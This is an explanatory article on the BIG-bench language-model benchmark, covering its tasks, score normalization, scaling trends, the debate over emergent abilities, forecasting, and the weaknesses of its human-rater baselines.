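# BIG-bench: language model scores rose steadily with size but stayed far below the best human raters

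## What BIG-bench tested and what it found in 2022

BIG-bench is a collection of 204 tasks for testing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and researchers usually measure its size by its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The name is short for Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark. A benchmark is a shared set of test problems for comparing models, and the "imitation game" was Alan Turing's test of whether a computer could answer questions in a convincingly human way. Researchers at Google started the project in 2020 and released it in June 2022 with about 450 co-authors. Average scores rose steadily as models grew, but even the largest models scored far below the best of the people who attempted the same tasks.

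### Why Google asked other people for tasks

In 2020, Ethan Dyer and others at Google Research expected language models to have transformative effects but did not know what they would be, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023). So they asked the research community for hard and varied problems that would show the limits of the models' abilities.

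Most existing benchmarks had narrow targets, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains in its account of BIG-bench, and they often tested things that language models could already do. Such tests cannot reveal an ability that nobody thought to look for. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a news item on the release, names three benchmarks that the organisers found too narrow: SuperGLUE (language understanding), SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

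The organisers of the *Workshop on Enormous Language Models* at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, invited participants to submit tasks instead of research papers. Teams at Google and OpenAI committed to running their best models on the whole set. Few university groups could afford to train a giant model, but anyone could write a task, which is why the author list is so long. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023), the paper that presents the benchmark, lists 450 authors at 132 institutions.

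### What the tasks are like

Contributors had to explain why the ability they wanted to test mattered. The organisers then selected tasks using ten criteria. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* lists some of them: a task had to make sense to humans, be unsolved by current models, and be "not solvable by memorizing the internet". The submitted tasks covered subjects including linguistics, childhood development, mathematics, biology, physics, social bias and software development.

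In one task, the model has to name the film that a row of emojis describes. Quanta Magazine compared answers from models of different sizes to a row that stood for *Finding Nemo*. The simplest models gave rambling answers about "a man who is a man who is a man". Medium-sized ones answered *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex model answered correctly on the first try. None of these models had been trained specifically to solve emoji riddles, and the organisers hoped to find unplanned abilities of this kind.

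A chess task gives the model a position written out as text and asks for the single move that wins the game. The model has to keep track of where every piece stands, so a move that merely looks like chess isn't enough. The Decoder's *Google explores emergent abilities in large AI models* reported that chess was still among dozens of BIG-bench tasks that no large language model had solved in 2022. Other, stranger tasks ask the model to play a role in a mock courtroom trial or find an English equivalent for a Kiswahili proverb.

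Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022) describes two formats that contributors could use to build a task. The simpler one is a file of questions with target answers, which the scoring software compares with the model's output. The other is a Python program that has the model continue a text or measures the probability the model assigns to a particular answer. The organisers also picked a small subset, BIG-bench Lite, for people who lacked the resources to run every task.

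### The models, and how they took the test

The organisers ran the tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3 family and on BIG-G, a family Google developed from its LaMDA model. They also had results from PaLM, a larger Google model. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu and colleagues collected more than 56,000 of the project's experiment records, including some from DeepMind's Gopher models, and set out the families side by side. A token, the unit in the last column, is a word or a piece of one.

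| Family | Developer | Parameters | Training text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-G, dense | Google | 2 million to 137 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| BIG-G, sparse | Google | 51 million to 46 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 125 million to 175 billion | 300 billion |
| PaLM | Google | 8, 62 and 540 billion | 780 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 44 million to 280 billion | 300 billion |

The model families differ in training text and design as well as size, so comparing a small GPT-3 model with a large PaLM model doesn't isolate the effect of size. Comparing the dense BIG-G models with one another comes closer to isolating it, because they share a design and training text and range from very small to very large.

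A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token. In a sparse model, the parameters are divided among many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing mechanism sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters without a matching rise in computation. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) describes an extreme case, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts that needed only as much computation as a dense model with 2 billion parameters.

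The organisers tested these models with few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in front of the question, and did not train any of them on the tasks. In a three-shot version of the film task, the model would see three rows of emojis, each with the right title, and then a fourth row with the title missing. The examples don't change the model's parameters, so nothing it picks up from them carries over to the next prompt. Ye and colleagues collected records for prompts with zero, one, two, three or five examples. They note that performance typically jumps between zero examples and one, and improves more evenly after that. A careful comparison of BIG-bench scores therefore uses the same number of examples for each model.

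### From answers to scores

Some tasks offer a list of options and others leave the model to write its own answer. This affects how to read the results, because a model guessing at random will be right a quarter of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options but almost never on a free-response question. Exact matching can also be harsh on free responses, giving "Nemo" no credit if the target is "Finding Nemo". For longer answers, some tasks use ROUGE, which measures how much wording the answer shares with a reference text. Each task has one preferred measure, chosen to suit it.

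Averages of such raw scores are hard to interpret. *PoETa v2* (Almeida, Pires and colleagues, 2025), a Portuguese benchmark that borrows some BIG-bench tasks, gives an example with one four-option task and one open-ended task. A model that guesses at random scores 25% on the first and roughly 0% on the second, for an average of 12.5%. A reader who did not know the mix of tasks might mistake that for a little ability.

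BIG-bench deals with this by rescaling each task before averaging. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the formula:

normalized score = (raw score − low score) / (high score − low score)

Multiplied by 100, this puts poor performance at 0 and very good performance at 100 on every task, whatever the original units.

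*Toward Next-Gen Language Models* gives raw scores for a multiple-choice task on Hindu mythology of about 76% for the best model, roughly 61% for the average person and 100% for the best person, with chance at 25%. If chance is the low score and 100% the high score, the best model gets (76 − 25) / (100 − 25), which is 68 on the new scale. The average person gets 48, and the best person stays at 100. The model's lead over the average person grows from 15 points to 20 because the 25 points that anyone could get by guessing no longer count. These low and high scores are chosen here for illustration, and the rescaled figures are not published BIG-bench results.

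A score can also fall below zero. A model with 20% on the mythology task would score about −7, which is worse than random guessing. *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), which used 21 BIG-bench tasks, mentions this possibility and describes the top of the scale as the level of human experts. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) more cautiously describe 100 as very good performance that one would expect experts to come close to. Under their wording, 100 is an expectation about experts, not the average score of the people who did the tasks.

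### The rise and the gap

*Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reports that the average accuracy of the BIG-G models on three-shot multiple-choice tasks rose from nearly 33% at a few million parameters to around 42% at more than a hundred billion. That is a gain of roughly two points for each tenfold increase in size.

DeepMind found that its own models also scored higher as they got larger. For *Scaling Language Models* (2021), its researchers tested the Gopher family on 62 of the multiple-choice tasks, with five examples in the prompt. When they subtracted the chance score from each question, the broad pattern stayed the same, so guessing did not produce the rise. The corrected scores followed the logarithm of model size more closely than the raw scores did.

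Scores rose slowly, though. At two points per tenfold increase in size, a BIG-G model would need ten further tenfold increases to get from 42% to 62%, which was impractical. This calculation only illustrates how slow the rise was, since it assumes that nothing changes except size. The average also obscures differences between tasks. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reported that performance improved smoothly with size on most tasks, while on some it stayed near zero and then jumped.

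Pawitan and Holmes report that the best models of 2022 averaged less than 20 across all tasks on the normalized scale, where experts would be expected to score close to 100. The best model beat the average human rater on several tasks, including the mythology questions. But no model of any size beat the best human rater on any task, though all the raters could search the internet.

Some of that gap was by design, because the organisers set out to collect tasks that models at the time could not do. This made a low average in 2022 almost guaranteed, so "under 20" does not measure how well models did on language work in general. Choosing hard tasks does not explain why larger models scored higher than smaller ones.

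### Why 42% and "under 20" can both be true

These two figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. The 42% is BIG-G's raw accuracy on multiple-choice tasks only. The figure under 20 is a normalized average over all the tasks for the best-performing models.

Rescaling alone removes most of the apparent conflict. If every multiple-choice question had four options, chance would be 25% and a score of 42% would become 17/75, or about 23 out of 100. With three options, chance would be a third and 42% would become 13. The real tasks vary in their number of options, so neither figure is exact, but both are far below 42. Free-response tasks lower the overall average further, because guessing earns no points on them and a model that gets nothing right on a task scores zero.

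In the four-option case, the same arithmetic lowers the smallest BIG-G models' score from 33% to about 11 and the largest models' score, as before, to 23. The adjusted score about doubles from the smallest models to the largest, though from a very low base, while the unadjusted score rises by about a quarter.

### What else changed with size

Srivastava and colleagues found that calibration, like accuracy, improved with scale but remained poor in absolute terms. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Social bias typically increased with scale where the context was ambiguous, though suitable prompts could reduce it. Synced also reported that bias could decrease with scale in narrow, unambiguous contexts.

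Srivastava and colleagues compared dense and sparse models and found performance "remarkably similar across model classes, though with benefits from sparsity". The similarity means that the general pattern was not a quirk of one company's architecture. Which type is better depends on what is held equal. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* points out that sparse models always look worse when compared by number of parameters, because most of those parameters are idle on any given token. But many earlier studies had found that sparse models perform better at a fixed budget of computation.

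## Whether the steady rise makes abilities predictable

A steady rise in scores with model size should let researchers forecast what a larger model will do before anyone pays to train it. In 2022, the average score over many tasks followed a regular pattern, but scores on individual tasks often did not. Researchers still disagree about how much of this irregularity comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

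### The case for regular patterns

When Google announced PaLM in April 2022, it compared the model with DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla on 58 BIG-bench tasks. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported that PaLM's average rose log-linearly with size, as the earlier models' averages had. In a log-linear rise, multiplying the size by a given factor always adds the same number of points, so going from 8 to 80 billion parameters adds as many as going from 80 to 800 billion. Narang and Chowdhery took this as a sign that the gains from scale had not yet levelled off. But PaLM came in only three sizes, too few to rule out a gentle curve.

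Ye and colleagues tested predictability much more thoroughly. They gave a small neural network four facts about each BIG-bench experiment: the model family, the number of parameters, the task, and the number of solved examples in the prompt. The network then had to predict the score on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned from most of their 56,143 records, which covered 51 models, and they tested it on a random tenth. It explained more than 95% of the variance in those scores, with a typical error of about 0.05. (Always guessing the average score would explain 0%, and perfect prediction 100%.)

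The network could also predict a new model family's other scores from its results on a few tasks. Eight well-chosen tasks worked about as well as the 23 in BIG-Bench Hard, a popular selection of BIG-bench tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater.

### Filling gaps is easier than forecasting

A random split makes prediction easy. If the network was trained on a model's scores on a task with one and three examples in the prompt, it can estimate the score with two by taking a value in between. Much of the success requires no knowledge of scaling. Ye and colleagues tried a simple baseline that used one fixed adjustment for each model and one for each task setting. It explained 71% of the variance, because some models are better than others and some tasks are easier.

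In a harder test, they held out blocks of scores, such as every score that certain model families got on a third of the tasks. The explained variance fell to 86%. This test resembles the problem of a developer who runs a new family on some of the tasks and wants to estimate its scores on the rest. But the network had still been trained on those families' scores on other tasks, and on other families' scores on the held-out tasks.

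Larger models were harder to predict than smaller ones. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues held out only the largest model of a family and used a network to predict its scores from all the other data. The predictions explained 70% of the variance in scores for GPT-3 but only 15% for PaLM, with a typical error for PaLM of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network could barely predict this PaLM model's individual scores, even though the model's average score fitted the log-linear trend.

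When the researchers included a tenth of the big PaLM model's scores in the network's training data, the figure rose from 15% to 68%. But they could only get those scores after the model had been trained.

### Abilities that appeared suddenly

Scores on individual tasks are hard to forecast partly because some stay close to random guessing up to a certain scale and then climb well above it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extending the flat part of the score curve for such an ability does not predict the climb.

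One example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a BIG-bench task that tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The paper measures scale by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near zero as training computation grew by several factors of ten, until GPT-3's scores jumped at about 2×10^22 operations (13 billion parameters) and LaMDA's at about 10^23 (68 billion).

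These thresholds differ by a factor of five, so you could not have predicted one family's threshold well from the other's. On 14 tasks, including the one with films and emojis, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while two larger models, GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data or a better design.

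Scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead experts, as happened with a test outside BIG-bench. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's basic design and suggested trying a different one. PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3.

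Two of Wei's co-authors also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their curves. They listed 58 tasks with smooth improvement, 67 with a jump and 45 on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these patterns, for example because the results were too noisy. They put the Hindu mythology and film tasks in the second group and the chess task in the third. This count doesn't match Quanta Magazine's statement that most tasks improved smoothly. Some of the difference may reflect judgement, since the two co-authors had no numerical cut-off for "near random".

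### How sudden jumps can produce a steady average

The average score can rise steadily with model size even if scores on individual tasks jump suddenly. For example, 100 tasks might each jump from 0% to 100% at its own threshold size, with the thresholds spread evenly across the five tenfold increases from 10 million to 1 trillion parameters. Then 20 tasks would jump during each tenfold increase, raising the average by 20 percentage points each time. The average would rise in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of size.

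Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 20 of them jump from a score of 0 to 100 at each step up in model size. A forecaster who had seen the average go from 0 to 20, 40 and 60 could correctly predict 80 for the next step, but not which 20 tasks would improve. BIG-G's average rose by only about two points per tenfold increase in size, which would take just two such jumps per hundred tasks.

The average score on a set of 100 tasks could rise in the same steady way whether every task improved gradually or each one jumped suddenly at a different model size. The average therefore doesn't show whether a single ability appears suddenly, and someone who cares about one ability, such as writing working code, has to look at how scores for that ability change with model size.

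### Whether the scoring rule creates the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many jumps in scores come from the choice of measure. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p^5.

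| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

Per-token accuracy rises by 20 points from each row to the next, but the all-or-nothing score rises by 14 points the first time and 42 the second. Longer answers make the effect stronger. Real tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but they found that the formula roughly matched the published curves.

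Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with 30% accuracy per token would get about one answer in 400 completely right, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. Gaps between model sizes have the same effect. GPT-3 has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so even a gradual climb in that range would look like a single leap.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance under all-or-nothing scoring. Finally, they deliberately produced jumps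 in image-recognition networks that were improving smoothly, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-bench appear under two measures, exact matching and multiple-choice accuracy. This is weaker evidence that the measures cause the jumps than it seems, because both measures are so common. After Ye and colleagues filtered their BIG-bench records, exact matching, multiple-choice accuracy and one version of ROUGE together accounted for 93% of those left. Most jumps would therefore appear under common measures whether or not the measures caused them.

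Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which they kept the models' outputs fixed and changed only the scoring method. They rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown jumps, using the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. They concluded that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, but they do not claim that such abilities are impossible.

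### The case that some jumps are real

In 2022, Wei and colleagues had scored three free-response BIG-bench tasks with measures that give partial credit, including ROUGE and a similar measure called BLEU, and the jumps remained. But in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, ROUGE and BLEU also dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, so scores on these measures may not rise smoothly even when a model improves smoothly.

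Multiple-choice tasks offer better evidence of real jumps in ability, because the model only has to pick an option and can't fail through one wrong token in a long answer. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argue that the Brier score, where lower is better, can improve on such tasks without any gain in ability. On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5, and one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. The second model scores better even though neither uses the question to tell the right option from the wrong ones.

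Du and colleagues apply this to the four LaMDA tasks for which Schaeffer and colleagues plotted Brier scores. By their calculation, only the largest model scored better than it would have by giving every option the same probability. The smooth improvement in smaller models would then reflect less overconfidence rather than a growing ability to answer. The calculation depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores. But Wei and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on three multiple-choice tasks, where the probabilities of right and wrong options moved together in smaller models and separated only at the scale where accuracy rose.

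Du and colleagues also trained their own models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tracked each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy stayed near 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then rose. The probability the models assigned to the correct answer, a continuous measure, began to rise at the same loss. They found similar thresholds on three BIG-bench tasks.

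Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores, so loss predicted scores better than size did. Loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so the value of 2.2 does not apply generally.

The scoring rule is a good explanation for the jumps in arithmetic but a less convincing one for some jumps in multiple-choice tasks. Even in arithmetic, the jump may matter to users, because someone who needs correct sums gains little from a model that gets most digits right. According to Quanta Magazine, Jason Wei and others have argued that only the right answer counts in arithmetic.

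Smooth progress underneath a jump helps researchers forecast the jump only if they can measure that progress early and convert it into the score they care about. In the five-token example this is easy, because a forecast of 90% per token implies 59% for whole answers. Real tasks are harder. Wei and colleagues found that loss was already improving before the jump on all six tasks they checked, but they could not use this to predict where the jump would come. In Quanta Magazine, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University similarly objected that Schaeffer's paper does not explain how to predict which measures will show a jump, or when.

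More recently, some researchers have looked inside models for an answer. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) consider an ability most convincingly emergent when a compact internal mechanism explains it and changing that mechanism changes the behaviour. By this standard, a sudden jump in scores is neither necessary nor sufficient. Researchers have begun to find such evidence for a handful of abilities, but have not yet tested most of the 137 that Wei catalogued.

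### Forecasting task scores in 2025 and 2026

Scores can't keep rising in a straight line on a test with a maximum score, so many forecasters fit an S-shaped curve, which is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that Owen (2024) found such a curve for BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU and concluded that performance on them is predictable. Both are collections of tasks, so scores on individual tasks may not follow a smooth curve even when the overall score does. *Capability Salience Vector* also notes that models trained on different text can score differently after the same amount of computation, and a forecast based only on computation will miss this difference.

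Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on forecasting task scores from the losses of smaller models. After a suitable mathematical transformation, the scores closely followed the expected linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely. The other 61% may still be predictable, but a forecaster would need to know in advance which kind of trend to expect.

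Forecasts can be accurate in narrower settings. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports accurate predictions of task performance for versions of Llama 2, a model family from Meta, based on training computation and the amount of text in the prompt. These models had either 7 or 13 billion parameters, so the study did not test forecasting across a large increase in size.

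*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) does not assume a fixed curve, because accuracy on a single task may improve, level off or get worse with scale. It uses a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, and the method also worked on model families it was not trained on. It clearly improves on the BIG-bench predictor of 2023. But it needs measured accuracy to start from, and its average error could be small even if it missed a few jumps.

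### A steady trend over time

The best-known steady trend in 2026 plots scores against time instead of model size. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks the highest score over time. That record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this kind of reasoning gained about 6 points a year.

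This trend is over time, not model size. Developers also change the training text, the training methods and the amount of computation a model uses for each answer from year to year. Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, scored 131 in March 2025, higher than the 112 that Falcon, with 180 billion, scored in September 2023. Size still mattered among similar models. The four LLaMA models that Meta released together in February 2023, which ranged from 7 to 65 billion parameters, scored 96, 100, 107 and 110 from smallest to largest.

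A trend over time can also change pace when methods change. GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023, and a rise of 6 points a year from there would give about 146 by June 2026. One of the first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 137 in September 2024, and a rise of 14 points a year from there would give about 161 by the same date. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162, close to the faster projection.

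## What the comparison with human raters shows

BIG-bench also found that models scored far below the best human raters. How much we can conclude about the models from this gap depends on who the raters were, how hard they tried, and whether the standard is the average rater or the best one.

### Who the raters were

According to the abstract of *Beyond the Imitation Game*, "a team of human expert raters performed all tasks" to provide a strong baseline. Neither the abstract nor *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* gives the number of raters, their fields of expertise, their pay or the time they had. The team as a whole covered the tasks, but individual members may not have done every task. Nobody is likely to be an expert in chess, Kiswahili proverbs and Hindu mythology, so on many tasks an "expert rater" may have been a careful non-specialist using a search engine.

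The scores also show the minimum number of people who did each task. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) lists the average and best human scores on each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. On a multi-step arithmetic task, the average was 10% and the best was 25%. At least three people must have done that task, because with only two, the average would have been 12.5% even if the second had scored zero. The same reasoning gives at least three people for three other tasks and at least two for the remaining 19. The true numbers could be much higher.

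### Two ways to read the gap

No model beat the best human rater on any task, but models were already doing well against the average rater. Narang and Chowdhery reported that the largest PaLM model, when given five solved examples, had a higher mean score than the average person across the 58 tasks that Google had used to compare PaLM with DeepMind's models. Synced's *Google & Stanford Team Applies Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Surpass Human Performance* reports that the same model beat the average rater on 65% of BIG-bench tasks.

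PaLM had a higher average score than the average person and won more tasks than it lost, so its lead probably did not come from a handful of tasks. The average alone could reflect a few huge wins among many losses, while the count ignores the size of each win. PaLM's lead is consistent with the best models' normalized average of under 20, because an average rater can also score well below 100.

On BIG-Bench Hard, Li and colleagues give an overall score of 68% for the average human rater and 95% for the best. A model that scored 80% would be 12 points ahead of the average rater but 15 points behind the best.

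### How luck raises the top score

BIG-bench calculates the "best rater" average from the highest human score on each task, so the scores can come from different people. Suppose one rater scores 100% at sorting words and 40% at spotting sarcasm, and another scores 40% and 100%. Each rater averages 70%, but the best-rater average is 100%.

A top score also benefits from luck. If five equally good raters each have an 80% chance of getting any question right on a 20-question test, each should get 16 right on average. Some will score higher and some lower by chance, and the best-rater standard keeps only the highest score.

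To find the expected top score, start with the chance that one rater makes at least *k* mistakes. Raising it to the fifth power gives the chance that all five do, which is the chance that even the top scorer makes at least *k* mistakes. Adding these chances for every *k* from 1 to 20 gives the top scorer's expected number of mistakes:

0.944 + 0.699 + 0.315 + 0.071 + 0.007 + … ≈ 2.04

The top scorer therefore gets about 18 of the 20 questions right on average, or 90%, although nobody in the group has an underlying accuracy above 80%. This overestimate grows with the number of raters and shrinks with the length of the test.

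| Equally good raters | Expected top score, 20 questions | Expected top score, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 85% | 82% |
| 5 | 90% | 83% |
| 10 | 93% | 84% |

A benchmark that uses the best human rater's score as its standard can raise that standard just by recruiting more people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) considered requiring a system to match the highest human score in a sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

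Majority voting can raise the human baseline further. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that most of the human scores in SuperGLUE, the older language-understanding benchmark, came from the majority answer of several people. If the 20 questions are yes-or-no questions and the five raters make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 94% of the time. The same five people can therefore set a human baseline of 80%, 90% or 94%, depending on how their answers are scored.

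However, luck among equally accurate raters does not fully explain the BIG-bench scores. The best rater got 100% on 18 of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. In the example with 20 questions, the chance that any of the five raters gets everything right is under 6%. So many perfect scores suggest either that the raters differed a lot in skill and effort, or that each of them answered only a few questions. With five questions, the chance of at least one perfect score rises to 86%. We would need to know how many questions each rater answered to tell these explanations apart.

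### The case for the best rater

An average human score includes people who misread the instructions, got bored or hurried. Declerck and colleagues report that workers on one SuperGLUE task earned $3.60 an hour, and suggest that the low pay may help explain why models beat them by so much. Outscoring underpaid and distracted people doesn't show that a model can match someone who is trying.

If one rater gets every question right, that also shows that the questions have answers a person can find, which makes it hard to blame a model's mistakes on a faulty answer key. Researchers in other areas of AI have long used the best available human as the opponent. Declerck and colleagues mention the chess computer Deep Blue, which played Garry Kasparov, and IBM's Watson, which played two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

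In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) test how well AI models design machine-learning experiments, and they too use the best expert attempt on each of eight tasks as the human baseline. They recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, at least two per task, and paid each to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. People and models then had the same budget of computing time and the same AI assistant to write the code. The best of two or more attempts still benefits from some luck, but here the reader knows how many experts there were and what resources they had.

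Even the best-rater score, though, can fall far short of what a capable and careful person can do. The arithmetic task in BIG-Bench Hard has questions such as ((−3 + 5 × 8 × −4) − (9 − 8 × −7)). A patient adult with pencil and paper can work out the answer, −228, yet the best rater got only a quarter of such questions right. Li and colleagues point out that the raters had no access to code, but this task hardly needs it. More likely, the raters had too little time or motivation.

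### When people disagree with the answer key

Some BIG-bench tasks require judgements on which reasonable people differ. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, recruited 117 new participants and gave them 30 questions from each of nine tests, seven of which were BIG-bench tasks. On those seven, participants agreed with the official answers about 70% of the time on average. Agreement was highest, at 88%, on simple ethical questions. It was only 45%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss, on a task about whether a remark is supportive.

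The answer key lists one of the remarks, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," as unsupportive, but the participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive. A rater who agreed with them would have lost a point.

The 70% figure is not an estimate for BIG-bench as a whole, because Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks and had participants move a slider for each option instead of picking one. On such tasks, a low average among raters may reflect a questionable answer key more than human error. A model that beats the average person may then be better at guessing what the task's author thought. Comparing models with the best rater does not solve this problem, because the top scorer may be the person whose opinions happen to match the key.

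### BIG-Bench Hard and chain-of-thought prompting

Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Google and Stanford looked at the tasks on which models still lost to the average rater. Their paper, *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, came out in October 2022, four months after BIG-bench. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, list the rules by which Suzgun's team selected the tasks. They dropped every task that

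- had more than three subtasks,
- had fewer than 103 examples,
- had no score from human raters,
- used a measure other than multiple choice or exact matching, or
- had already seen a model beat the average rater.

The 23 remaining tasks became BIG-Bench Hard. The third rule is odd if the raters performed all the tasks, and it suggests that some tasks had no usable human score.

The original BIG-bench evaluation used answer-only prompting, in which the solved examples show a question followed directly by its answer. Suzgun's team tried chain-of-thought prompting instead. They wrote three examples for each task with the reasoning between the question and the answer, and the models then wrote out their own reasoning before answering.

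One task asks for the value of logical expressions such as "not ((not not True))". With answer-only prompting, the model must immediately reply "True" or "False". Chain-of-thought prompting lets it first write that "not not True" is True, and then that "not True" is False. Writing out the steps lets the model do more computation before answering and refer back to its earlier results in the text.

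Synced reports how many of the 23 tasks each model then won against the average rater:

| Model | Developer | Tasks won, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Google | 10 |
| InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions | OpenAI | 15 |
| Codex, a model trained heavily on program code | OpenAI | 17 |

PaLM offers the cleanest comparison because it was among the models that had failed to beat the average rater on any of these tasks when asked directly, and nobody had since made it larger or trained it further. It could already beat the average rater on ten of the tasks in June 2022, but the way questions were asked in the first evaluation hid this ability. That evaluation was also uneven, because the raters could think a problem through before answering, while the models had to answer immediately.

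These 17 wins out of 23 are weak evidence about all 204 tasks in BIG-bench, because Suzgun's team had removed the tasks that models were already winning, along with many that had the wrong format. The wins were also only over the average rater, who did poorly on some of the tasks that suit a machine best. *Chain of Code* gives average human scores of 40% for working out the order of objects from clues and 48% for closing a sequence of brackets correctly. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues found that Codex owed its high average mainly to algorithmic tasks of this sort. On tasks that depend more on understanding language, chain-of-thought prompting helped it only modestly and sometimes made it worse.

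It is also unclear why the method works. The same researchers gave Codex examples rewritten so that the reasoning was nonsensical but still ended in the right answer. Codex's average score was only slightly lower than with valid reasoning and still higher than with answer-only prompting. The researchers also found logical errors in at least three of the original prompts, and Suzgun's team confirmed them. Codex evidently did not need examples with sound reasoning, and seeing the general form of a worked answer may have been enough. This matters for claims about how models reason, but it does not change the scores used in the comparison with the raters.

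### What a sound comparison would report

Three months before BIG-bench was released, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) observed in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that machine learning had no agreed way to measure human performance for comparison with models. Several groups have since worked out what such a method should include.

People and AI systems should be tested under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues want both to have the same instructions, solved examples, answer format and tools. BIG-bench's human raters could search the internet but its models could not, which favoured the raters. Declerck and colleagues add that both should answer the same questions. On one SuperGLUE task, the human score came from only 3% of the questions the models had to answer.

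Readers also need to know who the raters were. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. They also ask for the time allowed, the resources available and the incentives to do well. These details are relevant to tests in other subjects too. For instance, a reader who knew the time limit and the pay could judge whether raters scored 25% on the arithmetic task because of limited ability or because they rushed.

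The human scores need error margins as much as the model scores do. A model's three-point lead over the average of four raters may be due to chance. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks and found that most did not report whether their results were statistically significant.

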